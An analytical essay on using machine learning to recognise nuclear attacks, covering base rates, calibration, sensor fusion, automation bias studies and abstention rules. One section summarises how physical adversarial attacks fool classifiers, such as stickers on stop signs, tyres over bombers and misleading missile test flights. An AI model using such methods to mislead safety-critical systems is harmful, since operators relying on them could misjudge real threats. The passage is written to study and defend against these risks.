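The false-track filter has a large archive to draw on. Satellites have recorded thousands of real launches and far more false tracks, and analysts can usually tell afterwards which was which. A program for recognising a nuclear attack has no such archive because nobody has launched a nuclear missile at an enemy. Its designers have to use test flights, conventional attacks and simulations instead.

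Test flights are a poor substitute for data from real attacks. They are mostly single launches from familiar ranges in peacetime, often with advance notice, and they carry no live nuclear warhead. A real attack might involve hundreds of missiles from unfamiliar places, along with jamming and decoys.

The lack of examples also makes it harder to test for missed attacks than for false alarms. If a detector handles 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm, engineers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. A busy satellite could supply those events. Engineers would need about 300 attacks, all detected, to show with the same confidence that the detector misses fewer than one in 100.

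Even for ordinary launches, a filter with a perfect test score may still lose real tracks. The study of the false-track filter reported no lost real events, but Sodders does not give the number of real tracks. If only one track in 1,200 was real, the test included about 83 real tracks, and the true loss rate could be as high as 3.5%. If half of the tracks were real, the upper limit would be 0.006%. Losing a few tracks at random would not hide a large attack, but losing every track from a new kind of missile might. A test on old tracks would not reveal that flaw.

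Simulation can supply as many examples as engineers want. DIU counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data in a company's favour, and it also wants evidence that models perform well on representative test cases. But a simulator contains its designers' assumptions about the enemy. Suppose engineers train a program on real recordings of conventional missiles and simulated recordings of nuclear ones. The program could score 99% by learning to tell simulated recordings from real ones, perhaps because simulated plumes flicker less, without learning anything about warheads.

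### What 99% means after balanced training

A program can score well without ever identifying a very rare kind of example, such as a nuclear missile. Engineers often prevent this by training it on equal numbers of nuclear and non-nuclear missiles. The program then has to learn the differences between them, but its probabilities are calculated as if half of all missiles were nuclear.

A program trained in this way reports a 99% chance that a missile is nuclear. Those are odds of 99 to 1. The starting odds in training were even, so the measurements must have contributed a likelihood ratio of 99. In a war where one missile in 1,000 is nuclear, the starting odds are 1 to 999:

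99 × 1/999 ≈ 0.099

Odds of 0.099 to 1 are a probability of about 9%. The general correction is:

odds in use = program's odds × (odds of nuclear in use ÷ odds of nuclear in training)

The same "99%" can mean very different things, depending on how common nuclear missiles really are.

| Nuclear share in use | What an output of 99% means |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
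| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

The correction is easy to calculate if someone knows both shares. Engineers know the training share, but nobody knows the share in a future war. An officer who sees only "nuclear, 99%" cannot make the correction and may not know it is needed.

The correction also assumes that the likelihood ratio of 99 is accurate. If the two versions of a missile give nearly identical signals, a well-calibrated program could rarely report a ratio that high, so repeated 99% verdicts would be a reason to suspect the program.

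### When conditions change

Distribution shift occurs when people use a program in conditions that differ from those in its training data. It has many sources in missile warning, including new missiles, new satellites and the change from peace to war.

No public experiment measures how much accuracy a missile-warning classifier loses when the data change after training. For a related test in *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a neural network to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use, using images from 2002 to 2013. It classified about 60% of new images from the same years correctly, but only 53% of images from 2016 onwards. In the region where it did worst, its accuracy on the later images was 32%.

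The average therefore hid most of the damage. A warning program could likewise do well overall but badly on launches from one area or by one country. Image classifiers have improved since 2021, and engineers can retrain them as conditions change. Retraining works for land use because new labelled photographs keep arriving. The false-track filter could also learn from new launches, though a version trained on high-orbit satellites would need new data to handle low-orbit ones. On the first day of a nuclear crisis, however, engineers would have no data to retrain the warning program on.

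### Objects outside the categories

Distribution shift is worst when the new object belongs to none of the program's categories. Most neural-network classifiers turn their raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With two categories whose scores are *a* and *b*, the probability of the first is:

e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*)

The probability assigned to each category depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 2 and −3 give the first category 99.3%, and so do scores of −8 and −13, even if scores that low mean that the object looks like neither category.

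In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Methods for rejecting inputs unlike the training data have become much better since then, but designers have to add them.

The Oreshnik's first use in 2024 shows how a classifier could misidentify a new missile. Ukraine at first reported an intercontinental missile, the nearest familiar category. A program whose only categories were existing Russian missiles would also have had to choose one of them. If it had chosen a missile with only a nuclear version, everyone who relied on that answer would have started from a false positive for a nuclear warhead.

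### Confidence that does not match the record

Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a program is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Good calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

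Neural networks can be accurate but badly calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested one on photographs in 100 categories. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average, mostly because the confidence was too high. They reduced the gap to about one point by dividing all its scores by a single number, which they chose using labelled examples held back from training. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that some newer designs were much better calibrated even without this correction.

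This repair depends on having labelled examples from the conditions in which people will use the program. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) altered test images by increasing amounts, for example by blurring them. Calibration got worse as the changes grew, and good calibration on ordinary images did not guarantee it on altered ones.

Nobody can check the most important outputs, the program's estimates of whether a warhead is nuclear. To find out whether its "99% nuclear" estimates are right 99% of the time, engineers would need hundreds of them and the true answer for each. They could check the program's calibration on missile types or false tracks, but good results there would be weak evidence of good calibration on warheads.

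### Deliberate deception

Besides blur and bad weather, a classifier may face an enemy who is trying to fool it, and small changes can be enough. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The stickers looked like ordinary graffiti, but they caused a classifier to misclassify the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

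Commercial systems have proved harder to attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on products already in cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of one system, but most were much less effective than earlier research suggested. This was partly because the cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attack had to work continuously. A warning system that tracks a missile for several minutes might gain some of the same protection.

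An attacker would also have trouble testing an attack in advance. The sticker attacks relied on detailed access to the classifier or many attempts, and Russia cannot repeatedly show missiles to the American warning software and see how it classifies them. But Russia knows that American satellites watch its missile tests, so it could fly those tests in a misleading way, and a program trained on them would learn the wrong pattern.

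An attacker can use crude deception without knowing how the software works. Russia has covered parts of parked bombers with car tyres, and an American military technology official said in 2024 that this made them harder for image-recognition programs to identify as aircraft. Ballast, balloons and altered coatings could serve the same purpose for missiles. An attacker might use them to make a nuclear missile pass for a conventional one, which would cause a false negative. Making a conventional missile pass for a nuclear one is less likely, but a government might try it to frighten an opponent, as the United States did with its B-29s in 1948.

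Deception is also a risk for plans to predict launches before they happen. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the Pentagon is bringing AI into this work, which is part of an approach called "left of launch" that also includes sabotaging or bombing missiles on the ground. Predictions would depend on signs such as convoys and movements out of garrison, which a government can stage or hide. The article is a critic's reading of official documents and contracts, so it is better evidence that the Pentagon is interested than that it has a working system. But a wrong prediction could lead directly to an attack on nuclear forces before any missile had been launched.

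### One verdict from many sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, is the use of machine learning that most directly affects an existing safeguard, dual phenomenology. It can undermine that safeguard by hiding whether the satellite and the radar each detected an attack.

In an invented example, officers in a crisis put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000. A program multiplies the likelihood ratios from the satellite and the radar, treating their errors as independent.

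| | Satellite | Radar | Combined ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both support an attack | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 99% |
| Radar points against an attack | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 99% |

The screen would show 99% in both cases. The second would fail the dual phenomenology rule, because its radar reading is ten times as likely without an attack as with one. If the satellite's ratio of a million is correct, the 99% is also correct and the rule discards good evidence. If the ratio is wrong because of some new kind of glare, the rule stops a false alarm that could lead to disaster. Dual phenomenology therefore protects against errors in the program's sensor models, though fusion makes the best use of the data when those models are right.

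Richter and Tom examined how Chinese experts approach this choice. Military researchers published the multi-sensor designs in 2017, 2018 and 2021, partly to speed up recognition. Other Chinese researchers have tried to reduce false alarms within a single kind of sensor. One group studied the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites, and another combined several radar scans before accepting a detection. These are all technical solutions, and Richter and Tom found no specific proposals for political safeguards or rules that might slow the response.

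Chinese sources offer some evidence about priorities. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about false negatives, which presumably meant missed threats in general. More recently, an official publication praised the head of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

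Chinese experts take false alarms seriously. One wrote in the armed forces' newspaper in 2021 that the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 were reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China automates it. In 2024 the retired colonel Zhou Bo warned that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

Based on this research and these priorities, Richter and Tom suspect that China lacks robust dual phenomenology, though they acknowledge that fusion does not rule it out. They say three things would change their view: evidence that merged results only advise officers and do not form the basis for nuclear use, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion among Chinese leaders of false alarms. They found few signs of any of these in Chinese journals.

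There is strong evidence of Chinese interest in fusion but much weaker evidence that China lacks a two-sensor rule, because engineers publish papers about algorithms, while governments rarely publish their launch procedures. The papers on fusion may also have had little influence on the system China built.

The United States is moving in the same direction. FORGE centrally processes data that used to sit in separate systems, and Sodders reports plans to add the ground-based early-warning radars. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, one of the programme's managers, described matching a satellite detection with information from a radar. This matching could speed up dual phenomenology if officers still see the two reports separately. DIU asks for "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" (a record of where each piece of data came from). That would preserve the information the rule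 needs, provided someone has time to read it.

### What language models might do

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are better suited to handling text than to analysing radar signals. They could summarise intelligence reports, translate intercepted messages or search past incidents for similar cases. DIU wants its program to take in classified intelligence reports as well as sensor data, and language models are a natural fit for the reports. This matters when the warhead type is unknown because much of the useful evidence, such as a brigade's usual role or the movement of a convoy, reaches officers as text.

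Errors in AI summaries are hard to spot because a wrong summary reads as smoothly as a right one. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 answers that popular assistants gave to questions about the news and found major accuracy problems in 20%. Newer models may do better, and summarising a supplied report is easier than answering an open question. But if a model with a 1% error rate summarises 50 reports during a crisis, and its errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one summary is wrong.

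A model's most damaging error could be to omit a word that expresses uncertainty when it summarizes a report. If an analyst writes that a launcher "may" have met a vehicle that carries nuclear warheads, the model might summarize this as a confirmed meeting. If several offices then pass the summary on, a commander may count it as several sources. Checking the original report would prevent this, but people are most tempted to use a model when they have no time to read the originals. Agahi cites a conventional strike on 28 February 2026, which hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

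## How do people treat a machine's verdict?

Someone who receives a machine's verdict and has no time to check it can only accept or reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject the output even when there is good reason to believe it. In warning work, this often happens because the system has given so many false alarms that people have stopped paying attention to it.

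*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A crew makes an error of commission if it treats a conventional missile as nuclear because the system classified it that way. It would be an error of omission if the Space Force's false-track filter discarded a real missile and nobody looked for it.

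### Why frequent alarms and short deadlines make both worse

People check a machine less when it is usually right. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe flight-simulator experiments in which people using a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it did not point out, and followed it even when their training suggested the aircraft was in danger. A 2016 review of such research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more of these errors when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better filter could therefore make a crew less watchful.

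Frequent false alarms instead lead people to dismiss a machine's verdicts. In the earlier wartime example, a program that was right 90% of the time produced about 100 false "nuclear" verdicts for each true one. An operator who dismissed them all would be right 99% of the time but would miss every nuclear missile. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested responses to unreliable alarms and found that most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine. If the crew did the same, they would investigate about one "nuclear" verdict in 100. Horowitz and colleagues add that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm that makes mistakes than in a human who does.

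Short deadlines make it harder to correct either habit. If 60 conventional missiles arrived together, the same program would label about six of them nuclear. At five minutes each, one team would need half an hour to check those six, and many regional missiles land sooner than that. The team would have to apply a general rule about whether to trust the program, probably based on how it had performed that week.

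### What the experiments found

In the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned which features to look for and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right and whether the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

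Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by about two percentage points, and harder pictures raised it by three or four points.

These effects are small, and changing an answer is not in itself automation bias, because about half of the advice was correct. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they had got only 53% of the practice pictures right, when guessing would give 50%.

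Kahn and colleagues studied responses to wrong advice by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used the easier pictures, in which participants could see for themselves that the advice was wrong. They estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group. These estimates adjust for the cadets' much better performance during practice, when they got 77% right against 52%. Military training may explain the gap, but AI had also become much more familiar in the three years between the surveys.

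The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but no program for recognising nuclear attacks has been extensively tested on real ones.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably overstates distrust by a lot. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if it covered every easy round with AI advice, so it seems to count people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust.

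Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI system that recommends targets. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against drawing too much from one study.

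In that experiment, distrust favoured restraint because the AI was recommending a strike. In early warning, the effect of distrust could depend on the verdict. An officer who distrusts a "nuclear" verdict may wait, but one who distrusts a "conventional" verdict may assume the warhead is nuclear.

In an Australian experiment, people seemed largely to ignore labels imitating those of image-recognition software. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some films had the labels, and some of the labels were wrong. In some films, what the stranger was holding had a large effect on whether cadets chose correctly, but the labels had no significant effect in any film. The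 sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect. The cadets also knew that the labels could be wrong and could see the stranger, whereas a warning officer cannot see the missile.

Studies of senior officers have mostly asked them about AI instead of testing how they use it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in different AI systems, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, and it was higher when humans kept some control. These officers may one day advise a president, but their stated trust is weak evidence of what they would do with ten minutes left.

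None of these experiments tested nuclear warning. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) points out that the relevant systems are classified or do not yet exist, and proposes experimental wargames as a substitute.

### Two shootdowns

Military crews have made mistakes both when their system was right and when it was wrong. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* misread correct data from their system and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the Iraq war, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries accepted wrong data and shot down two friendly jets.

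| Aircraft | What the system displayed | What the crew believed | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | A climbing aircraft sending a civilian code | An Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship | An airliner with 290 people aboard |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | A missile designed to home in on radars | The same | A jet returning to base |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | The same | A jet returning from a mission |

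The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Flight 655 took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked it correctly. But one operator reported a military identification code, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground, and others then reported that the plane was descending. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress had led people to fit the data to the attack they expected. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, and everyone on the airliner died.

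Aegis showed the crew an altitude and a code, and they had to work out what the aircraft was. To see whether it was climbing, someone had to compare successive altitude readings. Kahn and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. A display that showed the word "climbing" might have helped more than any verdict about the type of aircraft.

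The Patriot crews had the opposite problem, because they had little to go on besides their system's verdict. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot's criteria for a radar-homing missile were very broad and that the jet's flight path happened to fit them. The jet also failed to answer the Patriot's electronic request to identify itself as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide and thought a missile was coming at them.

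Three airmen died in the two Patriot shootdowns. Both crews had the final say on whether to fire, but Horowitz and colleagues cite Army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units at the time. The British inquiry thought that if the first crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The wording of an alert

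In 1983, the Soviet satellite measured a bright spot of infrared light. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov, the duty officer, heard a siren and saw a large red screen flashing "launch" and "missile strike", with the confidence level at "highest". Calling the light a missile strike requires inferring that it came from a rocket, that the rocket was a missile, and that the missile was part of an attack. The computer and its designers had already made these inferences by the time Petrov saw the screen.

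A display could give the measurement first, for example "bright infrared source over a missile field, no radar track yet", which would make it easier to ask what else the source might be. But raw data can overwhelm people. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best way to reduce automation bias is to have people verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A brightness curve would be little use to an officer who had never learned to read one. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that recommendations with no visible reasoning can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

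Even an accurate label for a warhead can mislead, because "probably conventional" could mean a 49% chance that it is nuclear or a 1% chance. A commander who would act on anything above 10% needs to know which. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

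"Unknown" is more accurate when the measurements cannot distinguish the two warheads, but leaders who tend to assume the worst may read it as "nuclear". The crew of the *Vincennes* first labelled Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy". Only "unknown" described the evidence. The crew added "assumed enemy" under a rule for handling aircraft from Iran, and anyone who read the label quickly could mistake it for a finding.

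Numerical probabilities are clearer than verbal ones and may encourage caution. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found in 2017 that national security professionals given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those given verbal ones.

People often misunderstand what a number refers to. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and nearly half said 95%. A duty officer who saw "nuclear, 99%" would also have to work out what the number refers to, with much less time.

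Counts are easier to understand than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in 1995 that people solved Bayesian inference problems correctly about 46% of the time when given counts and 16% when given probabilities. A display could therefore show that 40 of the last 1,000 tracks with the same score were real missiles, but no such record exists for verdicts about warheads.

### What a human in the loop can check

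An officer who sees only a machine's verdict cannot catch its mistakes, although governments that promise to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons assume that the human can. If a program classifies a warhead as nuclear and the officer has no other information, the officer is just as likely to agree when the program is wrong as when it is right. The officer's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule, which means it is not evidence that the verdict is correct. Agreement from a second person who looks at the same screen isn't evidence either.

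Petrov could doubt his computer because he knew things it did not take into account, such as how new the system was. Human judgement is most useful for supplying this kind of context. Agahi argues that deciding whether a launch is a threat takes political and military knowledge that an AI system may lack.

That advantage could shrink if AI also supplies the context. If a language model summarises the same intelligence reports that a fusion program uses for its verdict, an officer who checks the verdict against the summary would count those reports twice. Shanahan warns that the newest AI models increase the risk of automation bias.

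To challenge a "nuclear" verdict, an officer would need to see how much of it came from the sensors and how much from the program's starting assumptions. If the sensors contributed nothing, the officer can turn to circumstantial evidence, such as which brigade fired the missile. Someone would have to provide that information separately and in time for the officer to use it.

The officer would also need permission to disagree. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because they can then share the blame with it. Procedures can also make people defer. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation orders its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are the organisation's, whatever the psychology of its staff.

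Practice can make it easier for crews to disagree with a machine, provided the exercises include cases where the machine is wrong. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues report that Patriot operators now rehearse situations like those of 2003. Warning crews could similarly rehearse cases where the program labels a conventional missile nuclear and, less often, cases where it labels a nuclear missile conventional.

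## How should a system behave when it cannot tell?

The designers of a program that sorts missiles into "nuclear" and "conventional" can also let it answer "cannot tell" when either label would be too risky. Engineers have studied classifiers that abstain in this way since the 1950s, and the rule for when to abstain is simple. It is harder to decide how bad each mistake would be and what people should do when the program answers "cannot tell".

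### When abstaining costs least

As before, *p* is the probability that a warhead is nuclear, C_miss is the cost of taking a nuclear warhead for a conventional one, and C_false is the cost of the opposite mistake. On average, the answer "conventional" costs *p* × C_miss and the answer "nuclear" costs (1 − *p*) × C_false. Abstaining has a cost too, C_abstain, because someone must spend time looking further. The program should abstain if that cost is below both of the others:

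C_abstain < *p* × C_miss and C_abstain < (1 − *p*) × C_false

The system abstains when *p* lies between C_abstain ÷ C_miss and 1 − C_abstain ÷ C_false. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for equal error costs, known as Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

| Cost of abstaining | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false positive | Range of *p* in which to abstain |
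|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 5% to 95% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.05% to 95% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.05% to 99.95% |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 40% to 60% |

Raising the penalty for a miss from 100 to 10,000 lowers the bottom of the range from 5% to 0.05%, so the program can answer "conventional" only if the chance of a nuclear warhead is below one in 2,000. The last row could describe a warning with two minutes left, when nobody has time to investigate further and abstaining is almost half as bad as a mistake.

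These costs are political judgements. Suppose one missile in 1,000 in a war is nuclear and the measurements give no information about the warhead, so *p* is 0.1% for every missile. The program then returns "conventional" every time with the costs in the first row, and "cannot tell" every time with those in the second. The only difference is someone's opinion of how bad it would be to miss a nuclear warhead, which depends on how a government values its people, its allies and its ability to retaliate. An engineer who leaves both costs at 100 because they have no instructions is still making a political judgement.

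No single weighting of the possible errors suits both a base commander's decision about shelters and a president's decision about a launch. The program could instead pass on *p* and the evidence behind it, and each user could apply a weighting that political leaders had approved for that decision.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, tried to avoid the problem by limiting how often a program may abstain on each class, and compared this with an older method that limits only the total. In one data set, on abalone (a shellfish), 8% of the examples belonged to the rarer class. With a 30% limit on abstentions and equal error costs, the older method abstained on 73% of the rare examples and recognised only 26% of the remaining rare examples, or about 7% of all the rare examples. The new method recognised about 60% of all the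 rare examples. An official who checked only the overall abstention rate would have missed the difference. But setting a limit for nuclear missiles requires labelled examples of them, which nobody has.

Abstention can still make a program less misleading. The hypothetical program that was right 90% of the time gave about 30 false "nuclear" verdicts among 300 missiles a day, and each missile it flagged had about a 0.9% chance of being nuclear. With the values in the second row, the program would label those 30 "cannot tell" and the other 270, which each have about a 0.01% chance of being nuclear, "conventional". The crew would get 30 requests for a closer look instead of 30 false alarms. At five minutes each, the checks would take two and a half hours a day.

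If nobody can find out more before the missile lands, a system that abstains only passes the same two-way choice to a person. "Cannot tell" is most useful when the system also gives a reason. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity, where the categories overlap in the measurements, from novelty, where an object is unlike anything in the training data. A conventional DF-26 would be ambiguous, while the Oreshnik's first flight would have been novel, and readings from a broken sensor might be too.

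An officer who sees "ambiguous" should turn to circumstantial evidence. One who sees "unfamiliar" should also doubt the program's estimate of the missile's type and range, and check the equipment.

### Answers that list both warhead types

A program can answer with a prediction set, which lists every label the program has not ruled out. For a missile, the set may contain "nuclear", "conventional", both or neither. The best-known method for building such sets is conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed.

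To decide whether "nuclear" belongs in the set, the program assumes the new missile is nuclear and scores how strange it would look with that label beside past examples. It then calculates the share of all examples, including the new one, that look at least as strange. If that share is 5% or less, it drops the label. It repeats the test for "conventional". *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a set with one label as a verdict, a set with both labels as ambiguous, and an empty set as novel.

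Conformal prediction guarantees that, with a 5% cut-off, its set of labels contains the true label at least 95% of the time, however poor the underlying classifier is. A poor classifier produces more sets with both labels. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the examples, old and new, is equally probable. A nuclear attack that followed years of test flights would break that condition.

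Even where the condition holds, the 95% applies to all the sets together, and the single-label verdicts can be less accurate. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors fall among the single-label sets. If 80 missiles in 100 get both labels and 20 get one, the five permitted errors could make a quarter of the verdicts wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for the error rate of single-label sets.

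The guarantee is also an average over all missiles. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can reach 90% by covering familiar cases and failing systematically on unfamiliar ones. If one missile in 1,000 is nuclear, a program that always lists only "conventional" is right 99.9% of the time.

Engineers can make the guarantee hold for nuclear missiles as a group by calibrating each class separately. The program then compares a new missile only with past nuclear ones, and drops "nuclear" from the set if no more than 5% of the examples look at least as unusual as the new missile. Because the new missile counts as one of the examples, this requires at least 19 past nuclear examples. With none, the program keeps "nuclear" in the set for every missile. For a weapon like the DF-26, this fairly reflects the evidence, but it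 gives officers no new information.

Simulated nuclear attacks could fill the gap, but the guarantee would cover only attacks that resemble the simulation. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the ordinary guarantee failed when the mix of classes in the test data changed. Calibrating each class separately protects against a change in the mix, but not against a change in how the missiles look. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if there is no limit on how the data may change, no method can find the right cut-off for every class without labelled examples from the new conditions.

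### What software may report and set off

Abstention governs the program's answer. Other rules could limit how that answer travels up the chain and what it can trigger.

One such rule would require each message to give the sensor's measurements first, then what the crew or program inferred from them, and then any standing assumption, such as the instruction to theatre-warning staff to give a worst case. An officer further up the chain could then reject an inference without losing the data. The idea follows from the 1983 alarm, and it would add a few seconds and take up space on the screen. Brightness readings would be useful to the officers who brief the president, though critics could fairly object that the president has no use for them.

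A related rule would keep the satellite and radar assessments separate until each is complete. Richter and Tom's argument supports this rule, though they do not propose it as a reform. They warn that operators with little time may prefer a confident merged verdict to agreement between two independent systems. A merged estimate, marked as advice, could still appear beneath the two separate ones.

Requiring both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before issuing a warning means missing more real attacks. If each sensor catches 99% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will catch about 98%, so the share missed roughly doubles. An enemy could also block every warning by destroying one kind of sensor. The system should therefore display "radar lost" separately and not count the loss as evidence for or against an attack.

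Software could also show which piece of evidence its classification depends on by recalculating the probability with each item left out. Suppose that one missile in ten is nuclear, and an informant reports a warhead convoy, which is six times as common before nuclear launches as before conventional ones. The report raises the probability that the missile is nuclear from 10% to 40%. An officer who sees both numbers knows that checking the informant is the most useful thing to do. This proposal follows from Bayes' rule, and the false radiation reading that contributed to the 1973 alert suggests that it would be useful. It can't show the effect of evidence that the program never received, and busy officers may ignore it.

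### Should software be able to raise an alert?

A stricter rule would let software lower an alert or call for a check but never raise an alert by itself. Agahi supports the first part of this rule when she suggests using AI to detect faulty sensors. The reason for the second part is that one country's alert could prompt another's, while a rival will probably never notice a call for a check.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet precedent for the danger. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and officials fed it selected data that mostly confirmed their suspicions. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

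Lowering an alert can do harm too. A program that dismisses a real attack leaves people out of shelters, even if Acton is right that such a miss adds little risk of escalation. The ability to dismiss alerts also gives hackers a target, since an enemy who could fake the signs of a sensor fault might hide an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of war games in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. It would be safer to let software lower a track's priority but keep it on the screen, with the reason for the change beside it.

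The Cuban missile crisis also provides a good argument against restricting too tightly what software can report. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) describes the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that reconnaissance photographed at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the crisis. A program that linked them in October 1962 would have raised the estimated danger and probably made an invasion less likely. The rule should therefore limit what actions software can trigger, but let it bring evidence to people's attention. Sheltering is a sensible exception to this limit because it threatens nobody.

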